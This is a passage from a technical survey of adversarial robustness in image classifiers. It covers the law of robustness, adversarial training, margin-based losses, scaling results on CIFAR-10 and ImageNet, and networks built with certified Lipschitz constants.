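$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (f(x_i) - y_i)^2 \leq \sigma^2 - \epsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{Lip}(f) \geq \tilde\Omega\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

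Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise level, the part of the label variation that the inputs can't explain, and $\epsilon$ is how far the training error falls below it. $\text{Lip}(f)$ is the global $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant, and $\tilde\Omega$ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

The noise level must be above zero, the model must depend smoothly on its parameters, and those parameters can't be enormous. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on almost all the data. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, and the law also holds for mixtures of such distributions.

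The proof is easiest to sketch with random labels of 1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can't take both values often, and the rarer one has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance that the function fits all $n$ labels is then at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. The bound can't be much improved, since a function with one smooth bump per example fits the data with $n(d+1)$ parameters and a constant Lipschitz bound.

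CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 150 million. If we ignore the hidden factors and scale images to length about 1, a model with 50,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of at least 55. The bound falls to 3.9 with 10 million parameters and to 1 with 150 million.

Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, so Bubeck and Sellke replace $d$ with a smaller effective dimension. For ImageNet, they guess a value about a hundred times smaller than the number of values per image and conclude that robust models might need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$. They call this discussion highly speculative, and the conclusion depends heavily on the guess. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which, with 14 million images, gives about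 $6 \times 10^8$ parameters, within the range of those networks.

The law gives a necessary condition for smoothness, so a network with $nd$ parameters can still be fragile. The widest networks in Vardi and colleagues' experiments had more than $nd$ parameters, but training didn't find a robust solution. A large global Lipschitz constant also doesn't prove that test images have small input margins, because the steep regions may lie elsewhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. The law also doesn't apply to a model whose training stops before its error falls below the noise level.

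Later work relaxes some of the conditions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution on a bounded region, but their bound for networks is $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $\sqrt{d}$. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) keeps the original bound under a weaker form of isoperimetry, but adds a condition on the model's capacity. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on weight size for two-layer ReLU networks, with a bound that is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The limit can't be removed for all deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law.

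The original theorem uses squared error, but image classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended the law to a family of losses that includes common classification losses. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a version for classifiers that is closer to a statement about the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant. A classifier that fits its training data with far fewer than $nd$ parameters must have either a steep score function or low average confidence.

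### Predictive but fragile features

Another possible cause is the data itself. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that images contain faint patterns that predict the class, even in new images, but can be reversed by small perturbations. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use these patterns because they improve its predictions.

Suppose each of 3,072 independent values is higher for cats than for dogs by an average of 0.1 standard deviations. One value alone barely separates the two classes, but a classifier that adds them all up is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who lowers every value in a cat picture by 0.1 standard deviations gives it exactly the statistics of a dog picture, so no classifier that relies on these values could tell the two apart. The input margin is small here because the classifier makes the best available use of the data, and a more robust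 classifier would have to use other features or be less accurate.

For their main evidence, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly towards another class and relabelled it as that class, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. A network trained only on these images still classified ordinary test images far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about the classes, which the theorems about random networks don't explain.

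Networks can be fragile even when the data has no predictive features. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random labels, so nothing in the inputs could predict the label of a new example, and the networks were still fragile. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged images by copying pixels, which added no information, but networks trained on the enlarged images were more fragile. A network that averaged the copied pixels would have been as robust as one trained on the original images, so the added fragility came from the networks.

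Daniely and Schacham also object to theories in which every classifier must be fragile, because people recognize the same images without being fooled. Some of these theories assume that the data spreads over the whole input space, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that real images don't, since neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The feature view avoids Daniely and Schacham's objection because it allows for robust features that people use but networks don't rely on.

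The two explanations can also apply to the same perturbation. When the classes are equally large, Vardi and colleagues' vector $\sum_i y_i x_i$ points from the average negative example to the average positive one. The difference between these averages is noise when the labels are random, but with real images it would usually help predict the class. A perturbation along this vector could then carry a predictive feature, even though the network is sensitive to it because of how training maximizes the margin.

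## How training changes margins and input gradients

Several training methods increase the distance from images to the decision boundary without guaranteeing a minimum distance. The most successful is adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. To a first approximation, this works like a penalty on the input gradient, but in the comparisons below, networks trained with such penalties are much easier to fool than adversarially trained ones.

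### Adversarial training and its first-order form

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small, which is a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon} J(x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In practice, training uses an attack to approximate the inner maximization. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used PGD with ten steps, which makes each training step require about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. An attack can miss the worst perturbation, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, the training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This does not guarantee robustness, so researchers have to test the finished network with attacks.

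If the loss is nearly linear within the allowed set, it is approximately $J(x,y) + \nabla_x J(x,y)\cdot\delta$. By the dual-norm formula, the second term can reach at most $\epsilon\|\nabla_x J\|_q$. The training problem then becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[J(x,y) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x J(x,y)\|_q\Big]$$

To first order, the adversarial training loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the input gradient. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the penalty uses the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, and FGSM finds the perturbation that increases the linearized loss by the amount of the penalty.

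The approximation can fail even for a linear network, because the loss itself curves. With two classes and a margin function $g$, the cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{-g})$. An attack on a linear classifier lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|\nabla g\|_q$, so the exact worst-case loss is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-g + \epsilon\|\nabla g\|_q}\big)$$

Suppose the margin is 5, the gradient norm is 200 and the budget is 8/255. The attack lowers the margin by 6.3, which changes the prediction and raises the loss from 0.007 to 1.52. The first-order form gives only 0.049, about a thirtieth of the true value. The gradient of the loss is small here because the network classifies the image with high confidence, so the penalty has little effect on an image that is easy to attack.

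The approximation also fails when the network's slope changes within the budget. The earlier function $g(x_1, x_2) = 2 - x_1 - 3\max(0, x_1 - 1)$ has a slope of −1 at the origin. For a budget of 1.5, the linear approximation gives a remaining margin of 0.5, but the true margin is −1.

Training on FGSM examples relies on the linear approximation but can make it inaccurate, as in the FGSM-trained model that PGD broke completely. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows how it depends on the budget. A CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at 2/255 kept 74.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network trained at 12/255 still classified 80.2% of unaltered images correctly, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. With a modified single-step training method, accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.1% at that budget.

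Single-step training remains attractive because it takes much less computation than multi-step training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), an unprotected single-step method collapsed in half its runs. With a guard that monitors training, none of four runs collapsed, and a ResNet-18 averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Only a multi-step method that used several times as much computation did better in that comparison. However, four runs is a small sample. If half of all runs collapse, four in a row will survive by chance one time in sixteen.

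### Gradient and curvature penalties

A gradient penalty adds a norm of the input gradient to the loss at each training image. Training with it requires no attack, but it does require differentiating that gradient with respect to the weights. The penalty measures the slope only at the image itself, so it can miss a steep region nearby.

A curvature penalty addresses this by also limiting how fast the slope changes. To second order,

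$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \nabla J(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. This matrix is far too large to compute for an image, but one can compare the gradient at the image with the gradient a short step away and penalize the difference. Locally linear regularization (LLR) instead searches the allowed set for the point where the loss departs most from its linear approximation, and penalizes that departure. If it succeeds, the first-order form becomes more accurate, though this alone doesn't make the gradient small.

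Smoothness penalties can also trade accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) for resistance to large perturbations. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, combined a penalty inspired by the Lipschitz constant with several other changes. Their CIFAR-10 network had 68.4% clean accuracy, compared with 90.9% for an adversarially trained network. It was more accurate than the adversarially trained network only for perturbations above an $\ell_2$ size of about 0.72, which is larger than the standard size of 0.5. Woods and colleagues tested their network only with a PGD-type attack, so its robustness to large perturbations is less certain.

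### Maximizing the input margin directly

One can also put an estimate of the input margin into the loss. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues used the first-order estimate. With $y$ as the correct class and $g_j = f_y - f_j$, their loss for each wrong class $j$ is

$$\max\left\{0,\; \gamma - \frac{g_j(x)}{\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_q}\right\}$$

The loss is zero once the estimated distance reaches a chosen minimum $\gamma$. If the network misclassifies the image, the estimate is negative, so the loss is larger than $\gamma$. Elsayed and colleagues combined the losses for all wrong classes by taking their sum or maximum, and also applied the loss to hidden layers. To save computation, they treated the denominator as a constant when updating the weights.

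Because this shortcut keeps the denominator fixed, training can seem to increase the distance just by scaling up the logits, which doesn't move the boundary.

The exact effect of a weight change is simple to derive. Let $\delta^*$ be the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary, where $g(x+\delta^*) = 0$. If a small change in the weights raises $g$ at that point, the boundary moves away by the increase divided by the slope there:

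$$\nabla_\theta\, d_{in}(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, g(x+\delta^*)}{\|\nabla_x\, g(x+\delta^*)\|_q}$$

To enlarge the input margin, training should therefore raise the correct class's lead at the nearest adversarial example. MMA training, which Gavin Ding and colleagues published in 2020, does this for images the network already classifies correctly. It in effect gives each image its own perturbation budget, whereas standard adversarial training uses the same one for all images.

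DyART, a 2023 method by Yuancheng Xu and colleagues, finds the boundary point with FAB and uses a more exact derivative of the margin. Enlarging one image's margin can shrink another's, so DyART gives more weight to images with small margins. It applies the margin loss only to correctly classified images, so it starts with a period of ordinary training.

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, added parts of DyART to Elsayed's loss one at a time. They used a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and measured margins only at the input and only to the strongest wrong class. The table shows the version of each model with the highest accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

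| Training | Clean | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Elsayed's loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| With initial ordinary training | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| With initial training and DyART's loss, heavily weighted | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Elsayed's loss with distances from FAB | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

Every variant of Elsayed's loss appeared robust under Auto-PGD but failed under AutoAttack. Inflated logits could explain this, since they mask the cross-entropy gradient that this version of Auto-PGD follows, but Brooks and colleagues didn't test this. They attribute DyART's success to its more accurate margin gradients rather than to more accurate distances, which didn't help on their own.

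Brooks and colleagues also conclude that giving more weight to small margins helps, but their evidence is weak. With the same overall weight on the margin loss as before, DyART's loss gave 26.8% under Auto-PGD, slightly less than Elsayed's. The result rose to 49.3% after they raised that weight from 25 to 1,000, which they didn't try with Elsayed's loss. AutoAttack also removed almost all of the gain.

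### Minimum and average margins

Wu and Yu argue in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 workshop paper, that ordinary training enlarges the smallest input margin in a dataset while shrinking most of the others. They define the minimum margin as the smallest distance from any training image to the decision boundary, and the average margin as the mean of these distances, counting the distance as negative for misclassified images.

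Increasing the minimum margin can reduce the average margin. Suppose the positive class has nine points at (4, 1) and one at (0, 1), and the negative class is its mirror image through the origin. A linear classifier with weights (0.8, 0.6) puts the nine points 3.8 from the boundary and the other 0.6, so the average is 3.48. The classifier with the largest minimum margin has weights (0, 1). Every point is exactly 1 from its boundary, so the minimum rises from 0.6 to 1 but the average falls from 3.48 to 1.

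Wu and Yu looked for this effect in a linear classifier trained to separate handwritten 0s from 1s. The minimum margin kept rising during training, as the margin-maximization theorem from the previous section predicts. But the average margin fell sharply after the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then continued to decline.

Wu and Yu report the same pattern for six models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including convolutional networks. But for the nonlinear models, they used the largest of 51,200 gradients sampled in a ball of radius 5 to estimate each distance. Like CLEVER's scores, these estimates can be too high or too low, so the result for the linear classifier is stronger evidence. They also note that the conflict doesn't arise in every dataset.

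One way to increase the average margin is to add a reward for large margins in the last hidden layer, up to a cap, and a penalty that keeps the layers' Lipschitz constants small. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, this raised accuracy under PGD attacks of $\ell_2$ size 0.4 from 10.0% to 35.7%. The Lipschitz penalty alone reached 32.6%, so it accounts for most of the gain.

The results for convolutional networks are less convincing. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD fell only from 97.9% to 97.3% as the perturbation budget grew from 0.5 to 2. A decline this slow is a warning sign of gradient masking. Rewarding large margins in the last layer can cause masking by producing large logits.

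### How far apart the classes are

If images of different classes were nearly identical, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether real images are this similar by measuring the $\ell_\infty$ distance from every image in four datasets to the nearest training image of another class. The datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

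| Dataset | Closest test–training pair | Closest training pair | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The researchers removed a few duplicates and very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. In every dataset, any two images from different classes were more than twice the usual perturbation budget apart, so an attacker with that budget could not turn them into the same image.

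Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes allow a robust and accurate classifier. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, let

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, X_i)}{r}$$

where $X_i$ is the set of all inputs in that class, and predict the class with the smallest value. At an input from class $y$, $f_y$ is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the input by less than $r$ changes each value by less than 1, so $f_y$ stays the smallest.

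The proof assumes access to every possible input in each class. With a finite training set, the same formula gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, which may label new images badly. The measured distances also cover only the images in the datasets, and a larger sample could contain closer pairs. The argument therefore makes it less plausible that accuracy and robustness must conflict on these datasets, but it doesn't show how to train a network that has both.

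Yang and colleagues also respond to a 2019 paper in which Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed data where any highly accurate classifier must be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. The classes in that construction overlap, and the result requires perturbations large enough to move one class's average onto the other's. Yang and colleagues argue that standard image datasets and perturbation budgets meet neither condition.

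### Smoothness, robustness and generalization

Yang and colleagues next asked why trained networks fall short of this ideal. For each test image, they searched the allowed set for the point $x'$ that maximizes $\|f(x) - f(x')\|_1 / \|x - x'\|_\infty$, and averaged the results. This estimates the local Lipschitz constant of the score vector from below, because the search may miss the steepest change.

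The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. TRADES adds a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, on the difference between the network's outputs for the original and altered images. Robust self-training (RST) combines the ordinary and adversarial losses. The attack is ten-step PGD. The accuracy on attacked training images comes from adding the reported generalization gap to the test accuracy.

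| Training | Clean test accuracy | Attacked test images | Attacked training images | Local Lipschitz value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0% | 0% | 425.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 28.5 |
| LLR | 91.4% | 22.1% | 26.6% | 94.7 |
| RST, weight 2 | 83.9% | 41.8% | 85.3% | 23.8 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 85.0% | 43.7% | 88.3% | 28.0 |
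| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% | 13.1 |

The more robust networks generally have lower Lipschitz values, but the value doesn't determine robustness. Networks trained with the gradient penalty and with TRADES at $\beta = 1$ have almost the same value, yet the TRADES network has twice the accuracy under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, the TRADES network with $\beta = 1$ has a higher Lipschitz value than the gradient penalty network (2,145 versus 887) but also higher accuracy under attack (79.9% versus 62.1%).

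This is consistent with the bound on the input margin, which depends on the ratio of logit margin to Lipschitz constant, but Yang and colleagues' tables don't include the logit margins. A network can also become too smooth. On a small MNIST network, raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 lowered the Lipschitz value from 7.8 to 2.9 and accuracy under attack from 96.7% to 93.7%.

The smoothness and robustness measurements both rely on gradient-based searches, so gradient masking could make a network look smooth and robust at once. Yang and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a second attack, but ten-step PGD probably overestimates robust accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that even 100-step PGD left accuracy 2.3 to 6 points higher than AutoAttack did on 11 ImageNet models.

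The gradient penalty and LLR don't make the network robust even on its training images. Adversarial training does, but accuracy under attack drops from 93.5% on training images to 43.5% on test images. Much of the input margin that adversarial training creates around training images doesn't carry over to new ones.

To reduce this gap, Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. For TRADES with $\beta = 6$ on CIFAR-10, dropout raised accuracy on attacked test images from 48.6% to 52.3% and lowered the Lipschitz value from 13.1 to 8.1. For adversarial training and RST, it narrowed the gap but slightly reduced this accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and emphasizes the amount of training data.

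### How far adversarial training has come

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how much more data and computation could help. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss with formulas based on

$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $E$ the loss that remains however large both become. Further terms account for the quality of the synthetic images. They used the results to choose the size of a larger network, which reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The previous record was 71.07%.

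The fitted curve levels off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect synthetic data. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with just over $10^{21}$ for the study's best network. This extrapolates the curve to nearly a billion times more computation, so the level of the plateau is very uncertain.

To find out what might cause a plateau, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered images that fooled the network or that it already misclassified. The researchers judged 727 of them invalid because too few labellers recognized the original class. Some clearly showed a different class. If people labelled all the other altered images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.5%.

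This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that the closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 0.212 apart, almost seven times the 0.031 budget, because they compared only images in the dataset. An altered horse that people see as another animal isn't in the dataset, although it is within 0.031 of the original. The distance between dataset images can therefore overstate how far an image can change before its correct label does.

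Later in 2024, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the CIFAR-10 record slightly. It takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation that removes small variations of each feature around its mean. Removing these variations can also block their gradients, so AutoAttack is weaker evidence for this gain than it would be for an ordinary network. For ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024) trained a large vision transformer first on DataComp-1B, about a billion web images, and then on ImageNet.

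| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Amini and colleagues | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and the 71.0% on ImageNet appear to be the highest published results. In July 2026, Bunzel found that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024 (*VanillaBench*, 2026). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10, but Amini and colleagues report a higher accuracy.

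Bunzel also compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary ones. The leading CIFAR-10 model was 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier, and the leading ImageNet model on RobustBench was 12.2 points below. Part of this gap comes from differences in architecture. Robust models with a published baseline for the same architecture were on average 7.9 points less accurate than that baseline on CIFAR-10 in $\ell_\infty$ and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The baselines come from different training recipes, so even these figures don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

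*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) made a more direct comparison by training the same architectures both ways, and reported a drop of about 10 points in clean accuracy on ImageNet. Its largest network reached 47.6% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues' model has higher clean and robust accuracy than the leading ImageNet model on RobustBench, so both can improve together within this range. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the extra data, the larger network and the additional compute.

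## Networks built with a known Lipschitz constant

A network made only of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz, so the logit margin from one forward pass gives a certified radius. Researchers have built such networks with up to two billion parameters, but the guarantees cover only small perturbations and the constraint lowers accuracy. The best published ImageNet network of this kind classifies 57.0% of test images correctly. For 41.2% of the images, the prediction is correct and has a certified $\ell_2$ radius of at least 36/255.

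### A certificate from one forward pass

If every layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so is their product, which bounds the constant of the whole network however deep it is. For $\ell_2$ perturbations, the bound for the whole score vector then gives the certified radius

$$r(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $m(x)$ is the logit margin. The most common radius in this research is 36/255, or about 0.141, which requires a margin of 0.2. A radius of 1 requires a margin of 1.41.

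A radius of 36/255 lets one colour value change by up to 36 intensity steps if the others stay fixed. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change equally, each can change by at most 0.65 of a step. The standard $\ell_2$ size for attacks on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, more than three times this radius. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

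The product of layer constants far overestimates the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction the most. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this problem. A square matrix $W$ is orthogonal if $W^\top W = I$, so all its singular values are 1 and it preserves the length of every vector. Limiting only the largest singular value to 1 would also make the layer 1-Lipschitz, but *LipSSD* (2026), which applies orthogonal layers to object detectors, points out that the smaller singular values would then weaken the gradients.

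### Penalties

Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cissé and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

$$R(W) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on this penalty changes each singular value $s$ to $s(3 - s^2)/2$. Repeated steps change a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Brau and colleagues note that this gradient step is the same as one step of Björck orthonormalization, an algorithm that finds the nearest orthogonal matrix.

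The weights change throughout training, so there is time for only a few such steps after each update, and the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal. The constant that the penalty was meant to enforce is therefore not guaranteed to bound the network's true Lipschitz constant, but one can still certify the network by computing an upper bound after training.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalized a network during training when the distance between its outputs for two sampled inputs was more than 0.032 times the distance between the inputs. After training, 25% of sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded that limit. The average ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, so the paper claims no certified radii.

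### Parameterizations

A parameterization makes the constraint hold exactly, whatever the training algorithm does. The algorithm adjusts a free matrix $\theta$, and a fixed formula turns it into the constrained matrix that the layer uses. The Cayley transform is one such formula:

$$A = \theta - \theta^\top, \qquad W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}$$

Because $A^\top = -A$, the transpose of $W$ is also its inverse, so $W$ is orthogonal. For example, take

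$$\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \cdot \frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The original matrix could stretch a vector by a factor of 3.41. The new one rotates every vector by about 53 degrees and leaves its length unchanged.

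The table also shows three other formulas applied to the same $\theta$. Spectral normalization divides $\theta$ by its largest singular value. AOL (almost-orthogonal layers) divides each column of $\theta$ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of $\theta^\top\theta$. SOC (skew orthogonal convolutions) uses the matrix exponential $I + A + A^2/2 + \dots$, which is also orthogonal.

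| Formula | First row of result | Second row of result | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1 | 0.5, 3 | 3.41, 1.61 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.59, 0.29 | 0.15, 0.88 | 1, 0.47 |
| AOL | 0.72, 0.27 | 0.18, 0.82 | 1, 0.54 |
| Cayley | 0.6, −0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 | 1, 1 |
| SOC | 0.88, 0.48 | −0.48, 0.88 | 1, 1 |

Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform can't produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, which in two dimensions are the reflections and the half-turn. The matrix exponential can produce the half-turn but not the reflections.

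Convolutions need extra work because their full matrices are large. The Cayley method moves the image into frequency space, where a convolution becomes a separate small matrix multiplication at each frequency, and applies the Cayley transform there. This takes a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer. SOC instead adds up the first few terms of the exponential by repeated convolution, and repeats this for each image. Stopping too early breaks the constraint. In the example above, stopping after $A^2/2$ gives a matrix that stretches every vector by 0.8%.

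*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) introduced SLL, which builds the activation into the layer and adds the result to the layer's input:

$$f(x) = x - 2\theta D^{-1}\,\text{ReLU}(\theta^\top x + b)$$

The diagonal matrix $D$ contains row sums like those in AOL. For a single input with $\theta = 1$ and $b = 0$, the layer computes $x - 2\max(0, x) = -|x|$, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

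### Optimizing on orthogonal matrices

The third approach starts with orthogonal matrices and changes them only in ways that keep them orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used it to train the two-billion-parameter network. The algorithm computes the ordinary gradient and removes the part that would break orthogonality. It then multiplies the weight matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix, which is a slight rotation. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the weight matrix stays orthogonal.

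Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would be slow. Large networks train with small steps, so two to four terms of its power series beyond the identity are usually enough. The resulting errors add up, so the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

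The method works on square matrices, not convolution kernels, so LipNeXt needs another way to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position and learns orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 85.0% to 62.2%. The design also avoids attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

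### Why ReLU loses gradient norm

A ReLU passes a gradient back unchanged if its input is positive and replaces it with zero if its input is negative. Suppose two neurons have inputs 3 and −4, and the gradient arriving from the next layer is $(0.6, 0.8)$, with length 1. ReLU turns it into $(0.6, 0)$, with length 0.6. An ordinary network can make up for this with larger weights, but a 1-Lipschitz layer can't lengthen a gradient, so shrinking by the same factor ten times would leave a length of about 0.006.

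The scores then change much more slowly than the Lipschitz constant allows, so the certified radius is smaller than it needs to be. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) studied networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and ReLU or any other increasing 1-Lipschitz activation applied to each neuron separately. They proved that such a network must be linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere.

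For example, a ReLU network can compute $|x|$ as $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, but both weight matrices then have norm $\sqrt{2}$. Scaling each matrix down to norm 1 gives $|x|/2$, which has half the permitted slope.

Anil and colleagues' alternative, GroupSort, divides the neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so the backward pass only reorders the gradient and doesn't change its length. GroupSort with groups of two is called MaxMin. A network with MaxMin can compute $|x|$ exactly. The first layer outputs $x/\sqrt{2}$ and $-x/\sqrt{2}$, MaxMin puts the larger one first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by $\sqrt{2}$.

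They also prove that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, but Brau and colleagues point out that the proof uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm and doesn't carry over directly to $\ell_2$. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) gives a simple function that MaxMin networks can't fit but networks with N-activations can. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

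The choice among activations that preserve gradient length has made little difference in practice. Hu and colleagues compared MaxMin with taking the absolute value of half, three quarters or all of the neurons. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 stayed between 72.5% and 73.2%.

### Why the loss has to create a margin

A 1-Lipschitz network could classify every image correctly with a margin of 0.001, and its certified radii would then be only 0.0007.

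Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) show in *LiST* that whether training creates larger margins depends on the loss. They used cross-entropy to train CIFAR-10 networks with different fixed Lipschitz constants. A network with constant $L$ is equivalent to a 1-Lipschitz network whose logits are multiplied by $L$ before the softmax. The two accuracy figures on the right use different perturbation sizes.

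| Lipschitz constant | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
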